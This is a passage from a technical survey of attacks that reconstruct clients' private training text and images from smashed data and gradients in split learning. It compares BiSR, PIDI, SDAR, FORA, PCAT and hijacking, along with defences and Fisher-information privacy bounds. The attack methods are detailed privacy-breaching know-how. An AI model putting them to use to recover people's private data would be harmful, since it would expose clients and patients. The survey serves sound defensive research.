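1. **Gradient matching.** The server guesses the labels, runs its own activations through the public copy of the client's last layers, and computes the gradient that those labels would produce. It adjusts the guess until this gradient matches the one the client returned.
2. **Smashed-data matching.** The server converts the improved text into embeddings and adjusts them until the public first layers turn them into hidden states like the client's. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest token's.

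Gradient matching recovers the input because the labels are the input text shifted by one token. The attack resembles *ExPLoit*, but the server already has a good surrogate for the last layers, so it only has to find the labels. The activations also arrive in order, so the server doesn't have to reorder the recovered words.

The table gives ROUGE-L scores on LLaMA2, with news articles as the auxiliary text. The autoencoder has the same architecture as the client's layers but does not use their public weights. The scores for gradient matching alone come from TAG, an older attack that Chen and colleagues adapted to this setting.

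| Private text | Autoencoder | Decoder on public layers | Gradient matching alone | BiSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, sensitive items only | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| School mathematics | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| PIQA | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Programming exercises | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Gradient matching needs no auxiliary text, and by itself it beat the decoder on programming exercises, for which news articles are poor training data. Chen and colleagues tested BiSR on LLaMA2, GPT2-large and ChatGLM3-6B, and it scored at least 0.86 on every dataset for all three models. On PIQA with LLaMA2, its token recovery rate was 92%.

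These tests used batches of two texts. Larger batches weakened both kinds of matching but not the decoder, and BiSR still did better than the decoder alone.

### Does fine-tuning protect the client?

Ordinary fine-tuning did not make the attack noticeably harder. Chen and colleagues let the client train its layers on programming exercises for up to 24,000 steps before split training on PIQA began. The size of the weight changes grew from 19.6 to 32.9, but BiSR's score rose from 0.93 to 0.95. BiSR also scored 0.96 against Vicuna, a model other researchers had fine-tuned from LLaMA2, with LLaMA2's original weights as the surrogate.

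Both tests use models that still work much like the original. A client that deliberately moves its layers away from the public weights is harder to attack.

### What noise does

A decoder trained without noise performs worse on noisy hidden states, so Chen and colleagues trained several decoders on hidden states with different amounts of noise, plus a small network that weights their outputs. For this to work, the server must anticipate the kind of noise, but not the exact amount.

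They tested three defences. One adds noise to each token's embedding and replaces the token with the one nearest the result. Another adds noise to the smashed data. The third, NoPeek, trains the client's layers with a penalty for statistical dependence between the smashed data and the input. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on PIQA for the weakest and strongest settings. Perplexity measures how uncertain the fine-tuned model is about the next token, so lower is better. LLaMA2's perplexity was about 16 without noise.

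| Defence | Perplexity | Ordinary decoder | Noise-trained decoder | With gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding noise, LLaMA2, weakest | 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Embedding noise, LLaMA2, strongest | 139 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Smashed-data noise, LLaMA2, weakest | 32 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Smashed-data noise, LLaMA2, strongest | 269 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| NoPeek, GPT2-large, weakest | 5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
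| NoPeek, GPT2-large, strongest | 93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Even the weakest noise doubled LLaMA2's perplexity. The strongest made the model useless, but the server still recovered more than half of the text. Gradient matching works despite the noise, probably because it affects only the input side. The client computes its loss on the true text, so the gradient it returns contains information about that text. But smashed-data matching made the reconstruction worse under heavy noise, because the server was then trying to reproduce the noise too.

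When the smashed data contained noise, the server attacked the output of the ninth block instead of the sixth. The server's blocks learn to suppress the noise during training, so the text is easier to reconstruct from the output a few blocks later.

### Prompts and responses

A client that generates text with the trained model still sends hidden states to the server, but no gradients. Gu and colleagues attack this stage. They tested Llama3.2-3B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the client holding the model's first four and last four blocks. The private text came from questions about company filings, medical questions and Dolly, a general instruction dataset.

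The server can recover a response by passing its own output through the public version of the client's last layers and picking the most likely token at each position. This method needs no auxiliary text or training, and it recovered responses with BLEU scores of 0.47 to 0.86. It works because the model generated the response, and the public layers often predict the same tokens. It recovered almost nothing of the prompts, because the user wrote them and the model cannot reliably predict them.

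Gu and colleagues trained a decoder for the prompts, following Chen and colleagues. They then refined the prompts and responses jointly, using a search that adjusts embeddings until they reproduce the client's hidden states. This search is unreliable on long texts, so their attack, PIDI, handles 50 tokens at a time and freezes each chunk before moving to the next, which works because later tokens cannot affect earlier hidden states. A final round adjusts all the chunks together.

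PIDI recovered prompts with BLEU scores of 0.84 to 1.00 and responses with scores of 0.66 to 0.98. But on medical questions with Qwen2.5, an ordinary search that started from an initial guess from the public layers recovered responses better than PIDI did (0.85 against 0.66).

Prompt recovery depends on the auxiliary text. Without the decoder's starting guess, the search scored at most 0.08 on prompts when it started from the public layers' guess and at most 0.27 when it started from a random one. The decoder needed only 50 examples, but Gu and colleagues drew them from the same training set the client used. A server with only public text might do worse.

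Keeping more of the model on the client weakened the attack a little. On the company filings with Llama3.2-3B, the average score fell from 0.95 when the client kept three blocks at each end of the model to 0.73 when it kept six.

### When the server has the current weights

The server is in an even stronger position when many clients fine-tune one model by federated learning, because they upload their updated layers for averaging. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* that the server knows the client's weights after every step. The server can then run its activations through the client's actual last layers and read the predicted text.

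This attack recovered counselling dialogues with ROUGE-1 scores of 0.65 to 0.71, but scored only 0.05 to 0.13 on short requests to a bank or a service assistant, which give the model little context to predict from. BiSR scored about 0.95 or more on all three kinds of text.

Jin and colleagues use this attack to explain why noise is a poor defence for language models. The server's decoder is the same next-token predictor that fine-tuning is meant to improve, so noise strong enough to break the decoder also breaks the training. With weaker noise, the decoder gets better as training continues. In their tests, the attack's scores on counselling dialogues rose during fine-tuning under both kinds of noise. BiSR scored at least 0.81 against those two defences on every model and dataset.

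### Public weights or public text?

The attacks make different demands on the server, as the table shows.

| Attack | Client weights used | Auxiliary text | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching alone | Public | None | Training text |
| Decoder on hidden states, Chen and colleagues | Public | Needed | Training text |
| BiSR, Chen and colleagues | Public | Needed for the decoder | Training text |
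| Public last layers, Gu and colleagues | Public | None | Responses |
| PIDI, Gu and colleagues | Public | 50 examples from the client's training set | Prompts and responses |
| Current last layers, Jin and colleagues | Current | None | Training text, mainly long texts |

None of these attacks trains a surrogate client on public data. The closest test is Chen and colleagues' experiment with an autoencoder that had no public weights. Its ROUGE-L scores were 0.33 to 0.60 on LLaMA2, 0.49 to 0.69 on ChatGLM3-6B and 0.64 to 0.86 on GPT2-large. The autoencoder also had no discriminator to match its codes to the client's, so its scores are weak evidence of how SDAR or FORA would perform on text.

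Liu and colleagues compare twelve reconstruction attacks, including PCAT, SDAR and FORA, by whether the attacker needs auxiliary data and what it must know about the client's architecture and weights. By their account, none of the twelve was designed for language models or tested on them, though they consider the ideas transferable in theory. A trained surrogate would be most useful against a client whose layers differ substantially from those of any public model, a situation that newer defences try to create.

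### Moving the client away from the public model

Gu and colleagues propose a defence, ADMI, that protects both ends of the model. It places a noisy bottleneck after the client's first layers and penalises the information that passes through it. It also trains the client's last layers to make different predictions from the public layers on the same input. The client starts with a warm-up phase in which the server's layers stay frozen and an extra client-side module helps the client's layers move away from their public weights.

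Without a defence, PIDI's average BLEU score was between 0.80 and 0.99. With the ADMI defence, it was below 0.08 in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen2.5 on Dolly, where PIDI scored 0.27. There, a much simpler attack using the public last layers recovered responses with a score of 0.76, compared with 0.81 without the defence. The client's last layers were apparently still too similar to the public ones. ADMI also slowed text generation by 18% to 25%.

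PrivPair, the defence by Jin and colleagues, instead gives the client two small networks that it never uploads, because the server needs a complete working model at the end of training and the client therefore cannot simply hide its last layers. One network disguises the smashed data before they leave the client, and the other corrects the activations that come back so that the client's last layers can use them. The client trains the two together on public conversations unrelated to its private task, aiming for a disguise that makes the server's predictions wrong but still lets the correction restore the right ones. The server's middle layers stay frozen, so they do not adapt to the disguise, and the client discards both networks after training.

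Under PrivPair, BiSR scored between 0 and 0.27, and the other attacks scored close to 0. Accuracy on the two classification tasks fell by at most 4.5 percentage points compared with undefended training. Training took almost 40% longer, mostly because of the initial preparation of the two networks, which happens only once and so adds proportionally less time to longer runs.

Jin and colleagues did not retrain BiSR's decoder on disguised data. They argue that the server cannot do so, because it cannot run the disguise and so has no matched pairs of text and disguised hidden states. But FORA needs no matched pairs, because it only matches distributions. A server attacking PrivPair could try to train a surrogate for the disguise in the same way. The surrogate would need to imitate only one small network, since the server already has the rest of the client's layers. The server also knows the objective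 that the client used to train that network. The tests of PrivPair do not include such an attacker.

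## How similar must the public data be, and which networks leak most?

A server that helps fine-tune a public language model usually starts with a close copy of the client's layers. When it helps train an image classifier from scratch, it has no such copy, so its attack depends on the auxiliary images and on how much information about each private image the client's layers pass on.

Researchers have mostly varied these conditions one at a time, and their "public" data are often not public in the everyday sense. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Pasquini and colleagues, the server's images mostly came from the same benchmark as the client's, and in PCAT's tests they mostly came from the private training set itself. Such images share the private images' cropping, resolution and method of collection, but pictures a server gathered from the internet might not.

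### How many images the server needs

Zhu and colleagues shrank SDAR's auxiliary set in steps, with ResNet-20 cut after the seventh block. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions at each set size, with size expressed as a share of the private set.

| Dataset | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0212 | 0.0232 | 0.0248 | 0.0297 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0220 | 0.0226 | 0.0257 | 0.0294 |
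| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0300 | 0.0342 | 0.0365 | 0.0409 |
| STL-10 | 0.0340 | 0.0366 | 0.0393 | 0.0457 |

With a twentieth of the data, the error rose by 34–40%. STL-10 has 13,000 images, so 5% of the client's half is about 325. With those, SDAR still had a lower error than PCAT had with twenty times as many (0.0747). The attack was less robust against PlainNet-20, which is ResNet-20 without its skip connections. On Tiny ImageNet, SDAR's error against that network rose from 0.0419 to 0.0650, slightly higher than PCAT's with the full auxiliary set (0.0610).

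FORA worked with even smaller shares. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reduced its auxiliary set from 5,000 to 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 (2% of the private set) and from 10,000 to 2,000 on CelebA (1.2%). The reconstructions got slightly worse but kept their outlines and most of their detail. But this was an easier test than SDAR's, because all of FORA's experiments on auxiliary data used the cut after the second layer, where the client sends 16,384 numbers per CIFAR-10 image, more than five times as many as the image contains.

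A small auxiliary set can be enough because the server needs it only to learn how image patches correspond to smashed data. The server receives smashed data for all the private images however few images it owns, so the discriminator always has plenty of real smashed data to learn from. Each auxiliary image also provides many examples of the correspondence, because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. After the seventh block of ResNet-20, each image supplies 64 positions, so 1,500 images supply 96,000 examples, though these are not independent because neighbouring positions cover overlapping patches.

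PCAT does not use the smashed data to train its surrogate, and it depends more on the number of images. On Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of its copied network rose from 45.4% with one image per class to 77.1% with 25.

### Images from another source

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* also ran FORA with auxiliary images from the test set of the client's own dataset and compared the results with those from a different collection. The table also includes two tests in which the auxiliary set lacked whole categories. Higher SSIM and PSNR and lower LPIPS mean a better reconstruction.

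| Private images | Auxiliary images | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test set | 0.832 | 22.78 | 0.207 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.830 | 22.19 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, no living things | 0.768 | 20.44 | 0.300 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, living things only | 0.732 | 18.43 | 0.395 |
| CelebA | CelebA test set | 0.777 | 21.55 | 0.264 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 0.476 | 17.11 | 0.381 |

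Changing the source of the public data hardly affected reconstructions of CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles. For faces, it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 4.4 decibels, which means nearly three times the squared error. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* suggests that face datasets are more sensitive to how their makers sampled and aligned the pictures. CIFAR-10 is so varied that a second collection of the same ten classes adds little. Cropped portraits resemble one another closely, so a small shift in where the eyes are changes the statistics at every position.

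A difference between the private and auxiliary images can teach the surrogate the wrong code, because the surrogate is trained to match the distribution of the client's codes. Suppose the brightness of private images is spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and that of auxiliary images from 0 to 0.6. The client computes 2x, so its codes run from 0 to 1.8. If the surrogate also computed 2x, its codes would run from 0 to 1.2, and the discriminator would easily tell them apart from the client's. Training therefore pushes the surrogate to 3x, which matches the client's range. The decoder then divides by three, so a private image with brightness 0.9 comes back as 0.6, and every other reconstruction is also a third too dark.

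The hijacking attack is open to the same error, since it pushes the client's codes towards the distribution of the pilot's. Yet Pasquini and colleagues got almost identical results when they attacked CelebA using UTKFace and when they swapped the two datasets. CelebA consists mostly of white adults, while UTKFace covers ages 0 to 116 and several ethnicities. With CelebA as the auxiliary set, the attack reconstructed infants and greyscale pictures, neither of which CelebA contains. No test runs both hijacking and FORA on the same pair of datasets, so hijacking may tolerate mismatched data better, or UTKFace may simply be closer to CelebA than FFHQ is.

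In a harder test, the server used STL-10, which has ten classes, to attack a client training on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. About 95% of the client's classes were absent from the server's data. The reconstructions had altered colours and missing details but were still recognisable. Matching two datasets whose colours differ would be expected to alter the colours.

*CausShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for parties that hold different features of the same records, describes the reconstructions from hijacking, UnSplit and PCAT as often limited in quality, particularly when the cut is deep or the auxiliary data differ in distribution from the private data. It credits SDAR and a newer active attack, URVFL, with better results. The claim about auxiliary data fits PCAT, whose copies got worse as the server's images moved from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. It fits hijacking less well, given the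 tests above, and does not apply to UnSplit, which uses no auxiliary data.

### Missing and extra classes

Pasquini and colleagues ran ten attacks on MNIST for 15,000 iterations each, leaving a different digit out of the auxiliary set each time. The error on the missing digit was only slightly higher than on the others, except when that digit was 0. They suggest that 0 is hard to build from what the network learns about other digits. The reconstructed zeros were still accurate.

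Zhu and colleagues removed classes from SDAR's auxiliary set on CIFAR-100. The reconstruction error was 0.0220 with all 100 classes, 0.0231 with five missing and 0.0329 with ten missing. The results with ten missing varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0070 compared with 0.0014 for the full set. Removing ten classes probably made the surrogate worse for the other 90 as well. The errors are averages over all private images, so if those classes had been unaffected, the missing ten would have needed an average error of about 0.13, nearly twice that of a blank image.

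FORA's results in the table above show that the kind of class missing from the public data matters as well as the number. Removing CIFAR-10's four vehicle classes harmed reconstruction more than removing its six animal classes. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* attributes this to the greater variety among non-living things, which helps the surrogate generalise.

PCAT's copied networks also worked when the public data lacked many classes. On MNIST, the copy stayed above 90% accuracy with four digits missing. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained alongside the server's layers on three classes did as well as one trained against the finished layers on nine. PCAT works on unseen classes because different classes share strokes and textures, and the other attacks probably do for the same reason.

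Extra classes in the public data are a different problem, because SDAR and PCAT can use only images from the client's own classes. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues could not use CIFAR-100 to attack CIFAR-10. A server could discard the unsuitable images, and SDAR's results with small public sets suggest that this would weaken the attack only slightly, as long as some suitable images remained. FORA and hijacking can use any image, but irrelevant ones would shift the distribution that these attacks try to match.

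### Depth, width and shortcuts

SDAR's error on CIFAR-10 rose with each extra block the client kept, from 0.0084 with four blocks to 0.0118 with five, 0.0140 with six and 0.0212 with seven. The smashed data stay the same size up to the sixth block, so the rise up to that point must come from depth alone. Their size halves at the seventh block, where the error grew more than at any earlier step. The same was true on the other three datasets. The seventh block also has about three times as many weights as the sixth, so the size of the smashed data may not be the only cause of the larger increase.

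Zhu and colleagues tested size more directly by halving and doubling the number of filters in every layer. SDAR reconstructed images better as the networks got wider, on all four datasets and with both ResNet-20 and PlainNet-20. Many people had assumed the opposite, that wider networks resist attack better because they are more complex. The effect was weak only for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where the standard network may already be wide enough to preserve most of the image.

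Smashed data can be compared across networks by how many values they contain per image pixel, where the original colour image has three. The table gives this number for each network, calculated from the published designs.

| Client's network and cut | Numbers sent per pixel |
|---|---|
| MobileNet after layer 2 (FORA's tests of auxiliary data) | 16 |
| VGG16 after layer 2 (PCAT on CIFAR-10) | 8 |
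| ResNet-20 after block 6 | 8 |
| ResNet-20 after block 7 | 4 |
| Hijacking attack's client, deepest cut | 4 |
| ResNet-20 with half the filters, after block 7 | 2 |

Only the last network has to compress a colour image. PCAT's client on CIFAR-10 sends as much data after four convolutions as ResNet-20 does after thirteen, at the end of its sixth block. This supports Zhu and colleagues' criticism that earlier attacks chose shallow cuts in overly wide networks. The criticism is less convincing for the hijacking attack, because its client at the deepest cut sends no more data per pixel than the network SDAR attacked.

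Leakage depends on the network's width at the cut, not on the width of the layers before it. Gao and Zhang gave a Tiny ImageNet client more filters in its earlier layers but kept its output the same size. PCAT's reconstruction error rose from 0.0362 to 0.0398, so the extra weights did not help the attacker. Adding layers without changing the output also made little difference (0.0339).

Skip connections, the only difference between ResNet-20 and PlainNet-20, have a clearer effect. With the network split after the seventh block, SDAR's error on CIFAR-10 was 0.0212 with them and 0.0350 without. On Tiny ImageNet it was 0.0300 and 0.0419. The CIFAR-10 error is 65% higher without skip connections, a larger difference than Zhu and colleagues suggest when they call the attacks "slightly more effective" on ResNet-20. Skip connections carry detail through to the split, and modern networks use them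 almost everywhere because they make deep networks easier to train.

### Knowing the client's design

The server gains little from knowing the client's architecture. When SDAR's surrogate lacked ResNet-20's skip connections, its error after the seventh block rose by about a fifth on CIFAR-10. The error rose less on the other datasets, from 0.0220 to 0.0232 on CIFAR-100, from 0.0300 to 0.0307 on Tiny ImageNet and from 0.0340 to 0.0370 on STL-10. PCAT's average error on CIFAR-10 was sometimes lower with the wrong architecture, though by less than the variation between runs.

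The surrogate has to produce the same codes as the client but need not compute them the same way. It needs enough capacity, as PCAT's poor results with a simpler surrogate on MNIST showed. A server that does not know the client's design should therefore choose a surrogate that is too large rather than too small.

### Clients with different data

Shabbir and colleagues point out that when clients take turns, the server is in nearly the same position as if a single client held all the data, because it works with one client at a time and all clients update the same weights. An attack on one client therefore carries over to many.

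The surrogate matches the clients' network most closely when the clients hold similar data. In Zhu and colleagues' test on Tiny ImageNet, where no two clients had a class in common, SDAR's error rose by 0.0083 when the number of clients went from one to two, and by only another 0.0036 when it went from two to ten. Zhu and colleagues suggest that conflicting updates keep the networks from converging, which gives the surrogate a less stable target.

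This is a limited kind of difference. All the clients' images came from one benchmark, and so did the server's. Hospitals may differ in their equipment and patients as well as in which diseases they treat. The test also doesn't cover SplitFed, where the clients' versions of f differ between averaging steps and the server would receive several slightly different encodings at once.

### Medical images

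An early test by Pasquini and colleagues comes closest to a real medical attack. They hijacked a client training on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions from different populations. The server had 900 images from ISIC-2016, a smaller and less diverse skin-cancer collection that shares no pictures with HAM10000. After 2,000 iterations, the attack had reconstructed the client's images. The paper shows sample reconstructions but reports no scores. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such images could be used to re-identify patients, but they did not test this.

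*DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) assumes a stronger attacker. It studies reconstruction from networks that outline structures in medical images, using three datasets that include HAM10000. The attacker saves smashed data from the first round of training and learns to decode them from the matching original images. The reconstructions looked most like the originals when no defence was used. This shows that the smashed data contain the images, but a server in the standard setting has no such pairs, so the result is only weak evidence of what an attacker could reconstruct with public data.

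*Guarding the Middle* (2026) states the more familiar assumption that the server knows the architecture of the client's layers and has data with similar features. However, its formula for training the decoder runs the attacker's data through the client's own layers, which requires their weights or the ability to query them. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) assumes the attacker can use auxiliary data from the same distribution as the private data, and even the client's weights. These assumptions make sense for a measure meant to cover many attacks, but they do not show how much mismatched data would protect a client.

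Several realistic mismatches remain untested. None of these experiments uses scans from one hospital's machine to reconstruct scans from another's, where differences in contrast could cause the same error as the brightness example. None combines difficulties either, such as attacking a deep cut with a few hundred images that come from another source and lack some classes. FORA's tests use images from a different source but at an easy cut, while SDAR's use a hard cut but images from the same source. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* also leaves open whether FORA works on larger models such as vision transformers, and what a server could do if it did not know the type of data.

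## How is the risk measured, and what do the measures miss?

No published experiment matches a particular hospital's scans, network and split point, so a hospital that wants to know its risk has to measure it, usually by running an attack and scoring the reconstructions. The score means little unless it is compared with what the attacker could have achieved without the smashed data.

### What would a guess score?

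An attacker who ignores the smashed data can return the same flat image in the average colour every time. This is the blank image that PCAT barely beat at the deepest ResNet-20 cut. Its mean squared error (MSE) is the variance of the colour values. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), a paper on network design, lists the standard deviations for CIFAR-10 as 0.2470 for red, 0.2435 for green and 0.2616 for blue, with values between 0 and 1. The average of their squares is

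(0.0610 + 0.0593 + 0.0684) / 3 = 0.0629.

The table restates the mean squared errors (MSE) that Zhu and colleagues measured on ResNet-20 as the share of error removed, 1 − MSE/0.0629, where 0.0629 is the error of a flat image. The flat image has a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 12.0 decibels.

| Cut after block | SDAR, MSE | SDAR, PSNR | SDAR, error removed | PCAT, MSE | PCAT, PSNR | PCAT, error removed |
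|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 20.8 | 87% | 0.0237 | 16.3 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 19.3 | 81% | 0.0337 | 14.7 | 46% |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 18.5 | 78% | 0.0382 | 14.2 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 16.7 | 66% | 0.0568 | 12.5 | 10% |

The guess's error depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 it is 0.0712. At the deepest cut, PCAT's error of 0.0430 is 40% lower than the guess's, and SDAR's error of 0.0220 is 69% lower.

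In vanilla split learning the server holds the labels, so it can improve its guess at a private image by returning the average image for that class. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, computed these averages for MNIST and found them surprisingly close to the originals, especially for the digits 7, 1 and 0. A recognisable MNIST digit may therefore show only that the attacker knows the label, which is just 3.3 bits of information for ten classes. This method fails on CIFAR-10, where the average cat image does not resemble any particular cat.

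### Comparing scores between papers

Squared error depends on the scale of the colour values. Pasquini and colleagues report the hijacking attack's errors on images scaled from −1 to 1. Differences are twice as large there as on a 0-to-1 scale, so squared errors are four times as large, and SDAR's 0.0212 would become 0.0848. PSNR stays the same if its formula uses the wider range. Some researchers also divide each colour by its standard deviation, which gives the flat guess an error of 1.

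Decibels are logarithmic, so ratios between them are misleading. For faces at the second cut, *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports 17.11 decibels for FORA, 12.05 for PCAT and 8.70 for UnSplit, and concludes that FORA was 1.42 times better than PCAT and 1.97 times better than UnSplit. The differences in decibels mean that PCAT's squared error was about 3.2 times FORA's, and UnSplit's was about 6.9 times FORA's.

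Averaging PSNR scores also gives a different result from averaging the errors and converting that average to decibels. For example, two images with errors of 0.001 and 0.039 score 30 and 14.1 decibels, which average 22. Their average error is 0.02, which converts to 17 decibels. Averaging PSNR image by image therefore tends to make an attack look stronger.

Sample pictures also need careful interpretation because papers select them differently. Zhu and colleagues show the best reconstructions from five trials, while Pasquini and colleagues show examples chosen at random.

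### One average for many records

An average error can hide a few badly exposed people. If an attack does no better than the flat guess on 990 records out of 1,000, with an error of 0.063, but reconstructs the other ten with an error of 0.001, which is about 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, the average is 0.0624. The attack looks like a failure, although ten people have lost almost all their privacy.

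Published scores rarely show how much the error varies from one photograph to the next. The standard deviations that Zhu and colleagues report, for example, measure variation between runs, not between photographs.

### Can the attacker identify the person?

Pixel error is a poor guide to whether somebody is recognisable. Adding 0.25 to every colour value in a portrait gives an MSE of 0.0625 (ignoring values that go past the maximum), about the same as a flat image of the average colour, but anyone who knew the person would still recognise them. A sharp photograph of something else would score about 0.126, because the MSE between two unrelated images is, on average, twice the pixel variance.

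Some leaks produce no image to score. Pasquini and colleagues, for example, inferred gender from hijacked smashed data without reconstructing a face. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) suggests that a measure of reconstruction risk probably also indicates the risk of inferring such properties, but does not prove it. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, warn that preventing accurate reconstruction does not necessarily prevent this kind of inference.

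Identification is easier to score when records contain discrete items. Maeng and colleagues attacked a film recommender that converts each user ID and film ID into a list of numbers. The attacker recovered approximate lists from the smashed data, then found the nearest entries in the recommender's user and film tables, so each guess was either right or wrong. For faces, the equivalent test is whether a face-recognition system picks the right person from a gallery.

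### A failed attack proves little

On ResNet-20 cut at the seventh block, SDAR removed more than six times as much of the error as PCAT did with the same auxiliary data. An auditor who tested only PCAT would have concluded that this was a fairly safe place to cut. Qiu and colleagues similarly observe that attacks on finished networks mostly worked on shallow, simply designed models until researchers began to use image generators.

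The measured risk also depends on how long the attack trains. SDAR's error kept falling throughout the experiments, so a shorter audit would have measured a lower risk. An attack score is therefore a lower bound on what the smashed data reveal, and a better or longer attack may recover more.

### Dependence between the input and the smashed data

Distance correlation is a measure that does not depend on a particular attack. It is high when inputs that are far apart tend to have smashed data that are far apart, and it is 0 only if the input and the smashed data are statistically independent. Some defences use it as a training penalty. It takes little compute, but Maeng and colleagues object that nobody has connected it to a concrete definition of privacy. A value of 0.3, for example, does not guarantee any minimum reconstruction error.

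Mutual information counts the bits that the smashed data Z reveal about the input X:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains. This has a clear meaning, but it is very hard to calculate for data with thousands of dimensions. The number of bits also does not show which facts have leaked. On MNIST, 3.3 bits are enough for a good likeness, while thousands of bits about the texture of a wall might harm nobody.

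### A lower limit on the attacker's error

Fisher information gives a limit that applies to every attack of a certain kind. It measures how sharply the smashed data respond to small changes in the input. Let J be the matrix of slopes, with one entry for each pair of a smashed number and an input number, and suppose the client adds random noise with standard deviation σ to everything it sends. The Fisher information matrix is

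F = JᵀJ / σ².

Maeng and colleagues summarise the Fisher information matrix F as dFIL = Tr(F)/d, the sum of its diagonal entries divided by the number of input values. By the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased attacker, meaning one whose errors average out to zero for every possible input, cannot achieve a mean squared error below 1/dFIL.

Suppose the client sends 2x plus noise with a variance of 0.04. The slope is 2, so dFIL = 4/0.04 = 100 and the limit is 0.01. The attacker reaches that limit by halving what it receives.

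Real attackers are not unbiased, because they know what images usually look like. If the noise had a variance of 0.4, dFIL would be 10 and the limit 0.1, but the flat guess already achieves 0.063. Maeng and colleagues therefore use the van Trees inequality, which covers any attacker:

average MSE ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + P).

P measures what the attacker knows beforehand, and it is large when the data are predictable. For a normal distribution with variance v, P is 1/v, so a variance of 0.063 gives P ≈ 15.9. The limit in the example becomes 1/(10 + 15.9), or about 0.039. If the smashed data contain no information about the private data, dFIL is 0 and the limit equals the error of the flat guess.

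This bound assumes an attacker who knows the client's layers exactly and lacks only the random noise. A server that has to train a surrogate can do no better, so the bound is also useful against attacks not yet invented.

### How well the limits held

Maeng and colleagues first tested the bound on artificial bell-shaped data, for which they could calculate P exactly. An attack that used knowledge of the distribution beat the Cramér–Rao limit, but neither it nor the other attack beat the van Trees limit.

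For real images, Maeng and colleagues had to estimate P by training a network on examples. The method requires a smooth distribution, so they added noise to the images themselves. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the bound held on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But for pixel values between 0 and 1, that noise varies as much as CIFAR-10 images do naturally, so about half of what the attacker had to reconstruct was random. With noise of 0.01, which leaves the images much closer to ordinary photographs, an attack on CIFAR-10 broke the bound. They suspect that their estimate of P was too low, and they recommend treating the bound as a guideline when P is uncertain.

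Hwang and colleagues instead estimate P with a public image generator, and their estimates violated a basic consistency check less often. They also tighten the formula. The earlier bound sums the information across all directions and then inverts the total, so one highly revealing direction can make the whole image look exposed. Suppose an input has two numbers, each with prior information of 16, and the client's layers add 968 to one and nothing to the other. The old formula gives 2/(984 + 16) = 0.002. The new one inverts each direction separately and averages the results, giving (1/984 + 1/16)/2 = 0.032. The higher figure is right because the attacker knows one number almost exactly but can only guess the other.

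In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack beat the new limits for noisy smashed data. The limits were tight for simple linear encoders and looser for deep, trained networks. The looser limits could mean that the formula misses some of the protection from depth or that the attacks were too weak, and the tests do not show which.

Hwang and colleagues also derive a limit for LPIPS, the perceptual distance, and describe it as the first such limit that works. The limit was always valid, but it barely changed as the smashed data became smaller, so it is less useful for comparing designs.

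### Most split learning adds no noise

Ordinary split learning sends the smashed data without noise, so the van Trees limit is zero and guarantees nothing. Hwang and colleagues prove a separate limit for noise-free clients, but it applies only if the client's layers ignore the same directions in every image. When the smashed data contain more numbers than the input, as they do at every ResNet-20 cut in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments, there may be no such directions, in which case this limit is also zero.

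Some directions survive so faintly that an auditor may want to count them as ignored. Hwang and colleagues do so when a direction's strength is below 0.0001 times that of the strongest. Real attacks broke the limits produced by a cut-off of 0.01, while a cut-off of zero was safe but gave very loose limits. Because the researchers chose the cut-off by checking it against attacks, the noise-free limit is only partly independent of those attacks.

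These limits also assume that the attacker sees only one encoding of each record, but the server receives a new one in every pass through the data. If the noise is fresh each time, the Fisher information from different passes adds up. With 100 passes and a client network that hardly changes, the limit for an unbiased attacker would be 100 times smaller. The server in vanilla split learning also knows the labels, which increases P.

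### Scores for comparing networks

A limit can still help a client compare designs. Hwang and colleagues define the ratio to ceiling as ln(ceiling/limit), where the ceiling is the limit when the smashed data reveal nothing. A ratio of 0 means the smashed data do not help the attacker. CIFAR-10 reconstructions had little meaningful content when the ratio was below 0.01, which puts the limit within 1% of the ceiling. Some MNIST digits were still legible at 0.005, so a safe value depends on the dataset.

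*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* turns Fisher information into a different score, FSInfo:

FSInfo = (1/2d)·E[ln det F] − ½ ln(2πe),

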